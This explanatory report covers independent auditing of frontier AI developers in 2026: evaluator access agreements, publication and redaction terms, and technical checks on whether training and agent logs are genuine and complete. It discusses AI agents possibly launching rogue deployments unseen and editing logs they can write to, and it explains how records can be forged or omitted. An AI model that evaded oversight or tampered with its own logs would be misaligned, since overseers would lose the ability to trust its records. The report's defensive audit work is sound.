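On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the companies pledged, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. The accord contains no terms for how such a review should work. President Trump called it "morally binding", which means an auditor cannot enforce it.

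The two leading developers had already promised more. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence".

Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic funds the work directly but said that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. It also acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The choice of Faculty drew criticism because Accenture also earns money from Anthropic's products. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to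 stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. It also notes that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

Nonprofit evaluators also depend on the companies, though less directly. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but NPR found in METR's disclosures that early access to unreleased models and free computing give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

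In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the negotiations that followed, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry proprietary information to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company employees observe the embedded teams and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

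Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that it did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI replied that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The replies do not refute much of the account, since Anthropic confirmed that it reserves the right to approve some evaluators' reports and OpenAI confirmed that it redacts.

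Reuters also described a public letter in which evaluators set out minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

### What the companies then agreed to

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Under the terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can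 publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted information.

This is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in this lowest tier, reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic described its partnerships other than METR's as early-stage, with more limited access, so Faculty was the first embedded evaluator it named but not the first with an employee's view.

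UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, summarising a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work, but the law gives bank examiners their access, and a bank cannot decline to renew it.

OpenAI's November terms are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets protocols for the four assessors on matters such as disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Apollo's access covers agreed claims and particular models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will see relevant code, datasets and the results of reinforcement-learning runs, and will be able to query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold information because of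 technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but not to avoid looking bad.

METR's first assessment at OpenAI concerns misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and METR sets its own priorities within that run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consultancy than to an audit.

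Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the fullest public account of any of these agreements, and it states that the access is less than an employee's.

| Agreement | Access | Conversations with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems much as for the company's risk assessors, without customer data, privileged material or architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
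| Apollo at OpenAI | Code, data, training results and checkpoints, for agreed claims, models and periods | Authorised staff; Apollo can propose names | Two reports; OpenAI can redact evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many past transcripts and safety documents, for six weeks | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can redact; no results on internal-only models |

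Transluce's staff will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may publish results only for released models. If the internal model behaved worse than the released ones, the public report could be accurate and still leave readers with too favourable an impression of the company. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people outside management would see them.

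#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Conversations with staff became contentious before these agreements existed. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reports. OpenAI disputed this, and no public evidence settles which account is right. Korbak had been the technical contact for two of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident.

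The effect on other employees matters to an auditor whichever account is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, they must now involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to more people. That helps an assessor who knows whom to ask for, but does little for an employee who wants to raise something without OpenAI knowing.

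California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over the matter. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so protection for employees who talk to an auditor has to come from the contract.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report as a working agreement

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each agreed to give METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also supplied non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report, which included a company's non-public information only with that company's approval.

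The assessment covered a company over a period, and METR designed it to be repeated. This avoids the usual rush before a release and includes models that the public never sees. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the access allowed a firmer conclusion than earlier projects had reached. METR judged that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small rogue deployment (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

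The agreement was less useful for testing claims about training. METR's evidence that monitors could rely on the models' reasoning included the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. Accidentally exposing the reasoning to graders, as Anthropic and OpenAI both found they had done, would not contradict such a statement. The agreement gave METR access to the models and let it talk with the companies, but checking a statement about a training run still requires the records of that run.

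### The case for limits

Trade secrets are the most common issue in these negotiations. The companies compete on training methods that would be valuable to rivals, and both Anthropic and OpenAI are considering stock-market listings. Few people have the skills to evaluate frontier models, so an evaluator may well work with a competitor next.

Some of the information that AI companies keep secret, such as model architecture, is also evidence that auditors need. METR's *Progress Report* called it crucial that the architecture of each company's best model made long chains of reasoning impossible without a written chain of thought, because this makes reading the chain of thought a useful safeguard. Architecture is now off limits to METR under its agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic also lists compute and training information as commercially sensitive, and compute accounting requires compute information.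 An auditor who is denied such information should identify which claims can't be tested without it and report them as untested.

Giving outside evaluators access also creates security risks. Each account is another way in for thieves, and some findings, such as a working method for misusing a model, would help attackers directly. Evaluators are also small organisations with less to spend on defence than the companies they assess. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up charges. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses.

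Privacy especially restricts access to records of public use, because customers' conversations with a model can include medical or business details that the company has promised to protect. The company can defensibly withhold these conversations from evaluators, but the evaluators then cannot check directly how a safeguard behaved with real customers.

All these reasons apply more strongly to letting copies of a record leave the site than to letting an auditor read it there. Most of the available remedies rely on that difference.

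### Ways of reading what cannot leave

The simplest remedy is for the auditor to read the records on site, working on the company's devices and taking away notes that the company has cleared. Both companies' embedded programmes provide such devices. This protects the material well, but the auditor cannot go back to a record after leaving, and the company can log every file the auditor opens and so learn what the auditor suspects. Company staff sitting in the room would learn the same, and their presence could discourage employees from speaking freely. If the company insists on observers, they should at least be people with no part in the work under audit.

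A *secure enclave* goes further by letting the auditor analyse data without reading it. It is a protected part of a processor that prevents the machine's owner from looking inside or changing the program it runs. The auditor writes an analysis program, and the company inspects it and agrees on what it may output. The company then loads the encrypted records, the program runs, and the hardware signs an attestation identifying the program. To check the claim that no grader received a model's chain of thought, the program could output only the number of grader inputs that contained reasoning.

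Such a count would reveal almost nothing about the tasks or the training method. But the program processes only what the company loads, so an enclave doesn't guard against the company leaving records out. An enclave also works better for questions the auditor can specify in advance than for open-ended searches. The company has to cap the number of queries, because enough narrow counts would let someone reconstruct the data.

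Redaction protects secrets at publication, and it is tolerable if readers learn that something is missing and whether it mattered. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. For Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed the redactions, including how much they covered. In California, a developer that redacts a document published under SB 53 must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the original for five years.

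A statement of what is missing does not replace the evidence, however. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by Mowshowitz in the thezvi newsletter, quotes METR's disclosure that Anthropic's redactions removed some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic had also redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Readers of METR's report at least know that they are relying on METR's judgment, but they cannot check whether the redacted findings support its conclusions.

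### The auditor's own secrets

Evaluators need confidentiality too. A test of a model's abilities or honesty loses its value if the questions reach the training data, because the model may then score well from having seen them. When an evaluator runs a test on a company's servers, the prompts end up in the company's logs, and the company may later train a model on those logs without any bad faith.

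The contract should forbid the company to train on the evaluator's material, limit who can read it, and set a date for deleting it. Where that is not enough, the evaluator can hold back part of the test, use it once, and then retire it. An enclave can also protect both sides by running the company's model on the evaluator's questions and releasing only the scores. The auditor should keep the sampling plan secret too, because if the company knows in advance which dates or training environments will be reviewed, the audit will test how well it prepares for reviews.

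### Terms to settle before work starts

The auditor has the most bargaining power before signing the contract, when the company still wants to announce the audit. After signing, the auditor has already committed staff, and the company holds the records.

The *scope* should list the claims to be tested, and then the models, checkpoints, clusters and months that each claim covers. Short periods make violations easy to miss. If a violation was equally likely in any of twelve months and the agreement covers four, even a perfect search has only a one in three chance of finding it. The agreement should also list what the company excluded and why, and the auditor should be free to publish that list.

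*Dates* in the contract need a remedy for delay. SecureBio agreed on five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before release but received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions for evaluators, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A simple clause would start the evaluation period only when the access works and extend the deadline by the length of any delay the company causes. The company should also suspend routine deletion of all records within the audit's scope from the day it signs.

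*Selection of data* determines how far a clean result can be trusted. The detection formula holds only for a random sample, and a reader of the audit report could not tell whether the sample was random or picked by the company. The auditor should therefore receive an index of all the records and draw the sample from it. Material that existed before the audit is also preferable to material written for it. METR (2025), reviewing an Anthropic risk report, listed existing internal documents separately from written answers and interviews.

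*Follow-up requests* are necessary because the first delivery usually shows what is missing. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident got a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they pointed out gaps. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI decides on each further request, but Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. A deadline for each answer would improve this arrangement, since a request still unanswered at the end of a six-week pilot has the same effect as a refusal.

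*Staff interviews* should be private, as METR proposed in October, and the auditor should choose whom to interview. If 200 people worked on a training run, five of them know of a problem, and the company authorises 20 at random, the chance that the list includes at least one of the five is about 41%. A company that chooses the names can make that chance much lower, even unintentionally, by putting forward managers who are used to speaking for it. The contract should let any employee approach the auditor, forbid retaliation, and specify how the auditor can use what people say. When Apollo asks OpenAI to vouch for something an employee said, OpenAI learns what was said and may be able to guess who said it.

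Publication terms should give the company a fixed period to comment and a closed list of grounds for redaction, with an outside person to settle disputes. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, which is somewhat removed from management but still part of OpenAI. The auditor also needs the right to describe every redaction that affected a conclusion. Contracts cannot remove every pressure on auditors. METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that, in drafting and redacting their Hugging Face report, they weighed the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. But if the company ends the work early, a contract can at least guarantee the auditor's right to publish what it has found so far and the date its access stopped.

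## Testing whether the logs are genuine

An auditor who obtains records under a contract still has to check whether they match what the software first wrote. That check depends largely on who could have changed the records along the way.

### From the event to the auditor's screen

A log entry goes through four steps. At *capture*, a program detects an event, such as the start of a training job, and writes a line about it. At *storage*, other software copies the line to a central database, where it stays until a retention rule deletes it. At *selection*, an employee runs a query to pick entries for the audit. At *export*, the employee saves the results to a file, often with parts redacted.

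| Step | The company | One employee | An intruder | An AI agent with write access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Could set the logger to skip some events | Could change the logging code | Could switch off the logger on a machine they control | Could edit the log if the logger runs where the agent works |
| Storage | Could rewrite the whole database | Could edit entries, with administrator rights | Could do the same with a stolen password | Could edit entries if its account can write to the database |
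| Selection | Could choose convenient dates or clusters | Could write a query that misses entries | Could interfere only while still inside | Could omit entries if staff use it to search |
| Export | Could edit the file | Could edit the file | Could replace the file before delivery | Could alter entries while converting or summarising them |

Entries omitted at selection remain in storage, so the auditor can still recover them by asking again, as the researchers in the Hugging Face inquiry did. Errors at capture are harder to detect because no earlier original exists, and they can happen without any intent to deceive. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the records written by *harnesses*, the programs that run an AI agent and carry out its actions. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected some of the model's replies, such as those requesting several actions at once, and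 recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the records still looked complete.

An auditor can check part of this table directly. The company can list every account that can write to the log database, including those its agents use, and the auditor can ask an engineer to try to change a test entry from an account that isn't on the list.

### Hash chains and outside time-stamps

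Tamper-evident logging uses a *hash function* to make later changes to a log detectable. A hash function turns any input into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, uses a typical procedure. The software gives each log entry a sequence number and computes its hash from the entry's contents, its number and the previous entry's hash, so every hash depends on the whole log up to that point. To check the log, a program recomputes the hashes from the start and reports the first place where the numbers or hashes do not match.

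The company then signs the latest hash with a private key and deposits it with an outside party at fixed intervals, perhaps every hour. This could be the auditor or a time-stamping service, which adds the time and its own signature. The outside party receives only the hash, so it learns nothing about the log's contents.

A toy hash function shows how this works. Suppose a scheduler logs the number of chips each job used. To get each new hash, multiply the previous hash by 17, add the number of chips, and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from zero. Someone later changes the second entry from 1,024 chips to 64.

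| Entry | Original chips | Original hash | Chips after the edit | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 512 | 512 | 512 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 728 (from 9,728) | 64 | 768 (from 8,768) |
| 3 | 256 | 632 (from 12,632) | 256 | 312 (from 13,312) |

If the forger changes only the number of chips, the second entry no longer matches its stored hash of 728. If the forger also replaces 728 with 768, the mismatch moves to the third entry. If the forger recomputes every hash, the log is internally consistent, but its final hash is 312, which doesn't match the 632 held by the outside party.

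The toy function is easy to defeat because changing the third entry to 576 chips would bring the final hash back to 632. SHA-256 prevents this kind of compensating change.

A hash lodged with an outside party is essential when the suspected forger is the company itself, because the company has the signing key and could sign a rewritten chain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log run by the operator may show tampering but still requires trust in the operator. An auditor should therefore get the lodged hashes from the outside party and check that they arrived on schedule.

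The interval between lodgings determines how long someone can alter an entry undetected. If the company lodges a hash every midnight, someone can change a 9 a.m. entry at any time in the next 15 hours without causing a mismatch. Lodging every hour reduces this window to an hour at most. A chain also can't reveal changes made to records before it was built. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) design for an untrusted logger, but they claim protection only for events recorded before the logger turned dishonest. If a company builds a chain over last year's logs a week before the audit, the chain shows only that nobody has changed them since then.

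Hash chains can be compatible with privacy rules. In the *aiAuthZ* design, each entry's hash covers a hash of the sensitive text rather than the text itself, so the chain still verifies after the company deletes the text at the end of its retention period. An auditor can then confirm that the entry existed but can no longer read the deleted text.

### Proving that one entry belongs

With a simple chain, an auditor who wants to check one entry against the final hash needs enough of every later entry's contents to recompute its hash. A *Merkle tree* avoids this. The software hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing and hashing until a single *root* hash remains, which the company lodges.

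If a log has eight entries, the company can prove that the third belongs to it by supplying that entry and three hashes: one for the fourth entry, one for the first pair, and one for the last four entries together. The auditor hashes the third entry, combines the result with the three hashes, and compares the final hash with the root. For a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes. According to *Right to History* (2026), Crosby and Wallach showed that 3 kilobytes of proof are enough for a log of 80 million events. The company should add a random value to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess a short entry's contents, hash the guess, and confirm it by comparing the hashes.

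This is useful for sampling grader inputs that the company regards as secret. If the company has lodged the root and the number of entries, the auditor can pick an entry at random, say number 48,213, and the company can't substitute a more convenient one. A similar proof shows that today's log extends last month's without changing it. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, already uses both kinds of proof for billions of certificates.

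### False entries and missing events

Hashes, signatures and outside time-stamps prove that a record has not changed since the company committed to it, but not that the record was true when the software wrote it or that the software recorded every event.

In the toy example, suppose the scheduler had recorded 64 chips for the second job from the start. The final hash would have been 312, the outside party would have held 312, and every check would have passed. If the scheduler had never recorded the second job, the chain would have ended in 960 and also passed.

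Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain to a real harness and making the harness write false records. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a made-up sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident logging system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

### Attestation

Signed hardware attestations from secure enclaves can address part of this problem. An auditor can use them to identify which program wrote the log entries, then read that program's code to see what it would leave out.

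The chip needs a private key, built in by the manufacturer, that the owner cannot extract. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. The auditor sends a fresh random number to prevent the company from replaying an old answer, and the hardware signs the number together with the hash. The auditor then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the hash against a copy of the approved program. This shows which program started, but not whether its input data were genuine. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's version also requires trusting NVIDIA's own system of keys.

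The technology works at small scale. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much it slowed one machine with eight chips. Training ran 10 to 13% slower, and well-configured inference only about 1 to 3% slower. Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai. They did not test security, and they did not measure traffic between machines, which matters a great deal for large runs. Meta's 16,000-chip run would fill 2,000 machines of this size.

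Newer hardware extends protection to larger groups of chips. NVIDIA says that its Rubin platform has the first protected environment that spans a whole rack, and that the 72-chip Vera Rubin system is in full production. However, the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) programme lists an NVIDIA talk on the challenge of attesting dozens of processors and switches as one system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, finds that most work on protected computing still concerns inference, that common attestation standards are lacking, and that demonstrations are far from production systems.

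Audits face a more basic difficulty because the company usually has physical access to the machines. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, a cheap attack that places a small device between a memory chip and the motherboard. The attacker also has to compromise the operating system, which is easy for the machine's owner. After about three minutes, nobody can trust the protections from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA on that machine. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says its products were never meant to resist this type of attack.

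That position makes sense for a cloud customer who trusts the data center's staff not to open the servers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that manufacturers have generally sacrificed resistance to physical attacks for speed. In an audit, though, the company under suspicion may own the data center. Attestation is more convincing if an independent cloud provider houses the machines, or if the auditor can inspect them for added hardware.

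### Snapshots of weights taken on the chip

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes having the chip record the training. At random moments, the chip's *firmware* (its built-in control software) briefly pauses the work and copies the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory to the company's storage. It then hashes the copy and either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server the auditor trusts. The timing is random because a company that knew the schedule could swap in other weights just before each snapshot.

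The auditor can later ask for the weights that produced any hash. The company cannot substitute different weights, since their hash would not match, and it must also supply a training transcript that accounts for the weights it provides.

At the proposal's example rate of one snapshot per chip every ten days, the Olmo pretraining run would have left about 4,070 snapshots. During its final 35 days, each chip would have had a 97% chance of recording at least one, so inspecting two or three chips would almost certainly reveal a snapshot.

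The firmware would have to read the right region of memory and interrupt the chip. The hardware would have to reject unsigned firmware and older versions without the logging feature, and chipmakers would have to sign only firmware that takes snapshots. The proposal assumes that a determined owner could still defeat the chip's protections, so it adds physical inspections for damage.

No frontier developer is known to offer auditors such a system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classifies both governance-grade attestation and cryptographic proof of training as needing further research and development. Part of that assessment is out of date, because Ansari cites a lack of support for multi-chip workloads, and Asad and Grunseid have since run such workloads on eight chips. Physical security and coordination across thousands of chips remain unsolved.

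Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a separate processor that sits with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and signs claims about the chip's work. They expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought developers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. They also argue that physical inspection can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

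In a weaker version that needs no new hardware, the company can hash each checkpoint as the training program saves it and send the hash to the auditor the same day. This proves that the checkpoint existed by that date, but not that the declared training run produced it.

### Comparing logs with different writers

Most auditors in 2026 will have none of these tools for the period under audit, and reading the logs carefully is a poor substitute. Dai and colleagues made one small change in each of 115 agent records and asked readers to tell altered records from clean ones. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones.

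Checking the records against a separate ledger worked much better, because the harness did not write the ledger. Dai and colleagues kept it outside the harness and used it to record the messages that passed between harness and model. On a set of runs for which they had fixed the rules in advance, checking each record against the ledger found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

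Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approved every email its agent sent outside the firm. The auditor tests a precise version of the claim, covering emails with attachments, using logs from the agent, the server that issues permissions, and the gateway that delivers the mail. For one email, all three logs show the same recipient and attached file. For another, the agent's log records that a user clicked to confirm, but the server's complete log contains no permission, so the claim is false. For a third, the server's log was lost when the firm moved its storage. Zhao treats that email as undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

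The same method applies to training runs. The scheduler's account of a job should agree with several other records:

| Record | Usual writer | Edits to the scheduler log it could expose | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network logs | Switches and storage servers | Changed times; machines missing from the job | Which training data the job used, if the traffic is encrypted |
| Power readings | The building's meters or the electricity supplier | Large changes in the number of chips or hours | Which job used the power |
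| Billing records | The cloud provider | Changed chip-hours | Anything about chips the company owns |

For example, the second part of the Olmo run used 1,024 chips for 35 days, or about 860,000 chip-hours. If each chip draws 1.2 kilowatts including its share of cooling (an illustrative figure), the job would have used about 1,030 megawatt-hours. If someone changed the scheduler entry to 512 chips, the log would account for only half of that energy. But if power use normally varies by 3%, an auditor could not tell from the meter that someone had deleted a 30-chip job from the log. The auditor could tell from a cloud provider's bill, which counts chip-hours directly.

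Ansari rates billing records and coarse power monitoring as usable now. Small discrepancies between logs are normal, since clocks differ and systems round figures differently. An auditor can measure the usual range of discrepancies on undisputed jobs, then look for entries outside it.

Agreement between logs is meaningful only if different people control them. If the same administrator can edit the scheduler and network databases, or both exports come from one dashboard, the auditor effectively has only one source.

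### Timestamps and requests for originals

A date in a file is weak evidence because the file's owner can usually change it. The order of events is harder to fake, since one event often depends on another. For example, an evaluation cannot use a checkpoint before the training program saves it, and a job cannot run code before someone writes it. An auditor can compare the job, checkpoint and evaluation records to look for impossible sequences.

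Version-control systems provide some help here. In Git, the most common one, each commit's identifier is a hash that covers the code and the previous commit's identifier, so the code history is already a hash chain. Engineers can set commit dates to anything they like. But if a commit's identifier appears in an old email to a contractor, that version of the code must have existed by the time the contractor received the email.

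The auditor should also choose some exported entries on the day of the check and compare them with the originals on the live system. Short notice leaves anyone who altered the logs little time to make several databases agree. Backups are especially useful because someone who edited the main database last week may not have edited a backup from last month.

How many originals to request depends on the suspected change. A random sample of 300 entries will probably include an altered one if 1% of the entries were changed, but if just one entry in 10,000 was changed, the sample has a 3% chance of including it. For a claim that depends on one event, such as the date of a safety review, the auditor should directly check the original entry for that event and every other log that should mention it.

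The auditor can also ask the company to hash all the logs within the audit's scope on the day it signs the contract and hand over the hashes. The hashes won't reveal changes made before then, but if the company later provides a log that doesn't match its hash, the auditor will know that it was changed after the audit began.

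## Testing whether the logs are complete

A log can pass every test of authenticity and still leave out a training run. Suppose a company's scheduler recorded 1,000 jobs, and the company altered ten of the entries before handing them all over. An auditor who checks 300 random entries against other evidence has a 97% chance of picking at least one altered entry. If the company instead deleted those ten entries, the auditor could check all 990 that remain and find nothing wrong, because no sample of the supplied records can include the missing ones.

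### Two directions of testing

An auditor can test whether a record is true by looking for evidence of the event it describes. If the scheduler lists a 36-hour job on 512 chips, the auditor looks for the checkpoints the job saved and the power those chips used.

To test whether records are missing, the auditor starts from evidence of an event and asks for the matching record, as financial auditors do when they search for unrecorded debts. In an AI audit, the starting point can be anything that a training run would leave outside the job log:

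| Starting point | Record to ask for | Innocent reason for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| A busy week in the power history of a rack of chips | Job log for those chips and hours | Hardware tests after a repair |
| A cloud provider's bill | Jobs on the rented machines | The company reserved machines and left them idle |
| An employee's account of a project | Jobs and code commits from the project | Wrong dates, or a project that never received chips |
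| A checkpoint in storage | The job that saved it | A copy of another developer's model |
| A delivery note for new chips | The scheduler that controls them | Spare parts still in boxes |

The auditor should choose the starting points, because a company that wanted to hide a run could send the power history of every rack except the ones it used for that run.

The supplied records can also point to missing ones. Many schedulers number jobs in order, so if a list goes from job 48,212 to job 48,214, the auditor has reason to ask for job 48,213, though some schedulers skip numbers for harmless reasons. A configuration file may name a starting checkpoint that no listed job produced. In an inquiry into AI agents, such as the one into the Hugging Face incident, a message that one agent received should be traceable to the sender's transcript.

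An auditor with a full inventory of chips can also pick a chip and an hour at random and ask the company what that chip was doing. If undeclared work took up 5% of all chip-hours, 60 draws would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those hours. The company would then have to name a job or claim the chip was idle, and the auditor can check either answer against the chip's power history.

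### Compute accounting

Compute accounting applies the event-to-record test to a whole cluster at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking that declared uses of chips are what the operator claims from checking that there are no undeclared uses, either in hidden data centers or in known ones. Compute accounting checks for undeclared uses in known data centers, where the declared uses should add up to the total compute used.

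The calculation has five steps. This example uses 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, over 30 days (2,592,000 seconds):

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | Inventory, checked against deliveries and racks | 100,000 |
| Multiply by peak speed and time | 100,000 × 10^15 × 2,592,000 | 2.6 × 10^26 operations |
| Adjust for utilisation | 40% of the peak | 1.04 × 10^26 operations |
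| Subtract declared workloads | 9.85 × 10^25 operations in the job records | 5 × 10^24 operations |
| Examine the remainder | 5% of the estimated total | To be explained |

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful work. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data, for one another and for repairs.

A remainder of 5 × 10^24 operations a month is equivalent to 5,000 chips running all month at the same utilisation. If all of it went into one model, the total would pass 10^25 operations in two months and 10^26 in about nineteen. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10^26. A gap of 5% could therefore hide a regulated model, although it might also consist of small tests, crashed jobs and rounding.

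#### Uncertainty about utilisation

The 40% figure is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it:

| Utilisation | Estimated computation | Remainder after declared work |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 9.1 × 10^25 | −8 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 1.04 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^24 |
| 45% | 1.17 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^25 |

At 35% utilisation, the company appears to have declared more work than its chips could have done. At 45%, the remainder passes 10^25 operations in 17 days. Each percentage point of utilisation represents 2.6 × 10^24 operations, so the gap in the example is two percentage points. An auditor who knows utilisation only to within five points cannot tell whether the gap exists.

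The Olmo run shows how easily an estimate can be wrong by that much. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token. Each chip training the 32-billion-weight model processed 1,960 tokens a second, so it did about 3.8 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 38% of the peak speed in the example. The average falls to about 30% over the run's full calendar time, which includes crashes and slow periods. Both figures are correct, but using one in place of the other would shift the estimate by nearly four times the gap.

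Auditors can avoid estimating how efficiently each job ran by counting chip-hours instead of operations. The example cluster had 72 million chip-hours available in the month. The scheduler records how many each job used, so the auditor can subtract those from the total. Scher and Thiergart write that a data center would then argue that too few chip-hours are left for a violation once the auditor has verified the data center's registry of jobs.

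That argument has two weak points. First, a declared job may have needed fewer chip-hours than the log assigns to it, leaving the rest for something else. To rule this out, an auditor has to know how fast the job could have run. Baker and colleagues describe estimating a workload's best achievable utilisation as an open research problem, but re-running a sample of the job would give a measured figure. Second, chips listed as idle may have been working.

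#### What a power meter can rule out

A busy chip draws much more power than an idle one, so power readings give some indication of how much computation took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a trusted power meter would miss. They found that the energy used per operation varies too much for power alone to give a tight limit. An operation on 32-bit numbers with unfavourable data used 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while one on 8-bit zeros used 0.79. Even within a single 16-bit format, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

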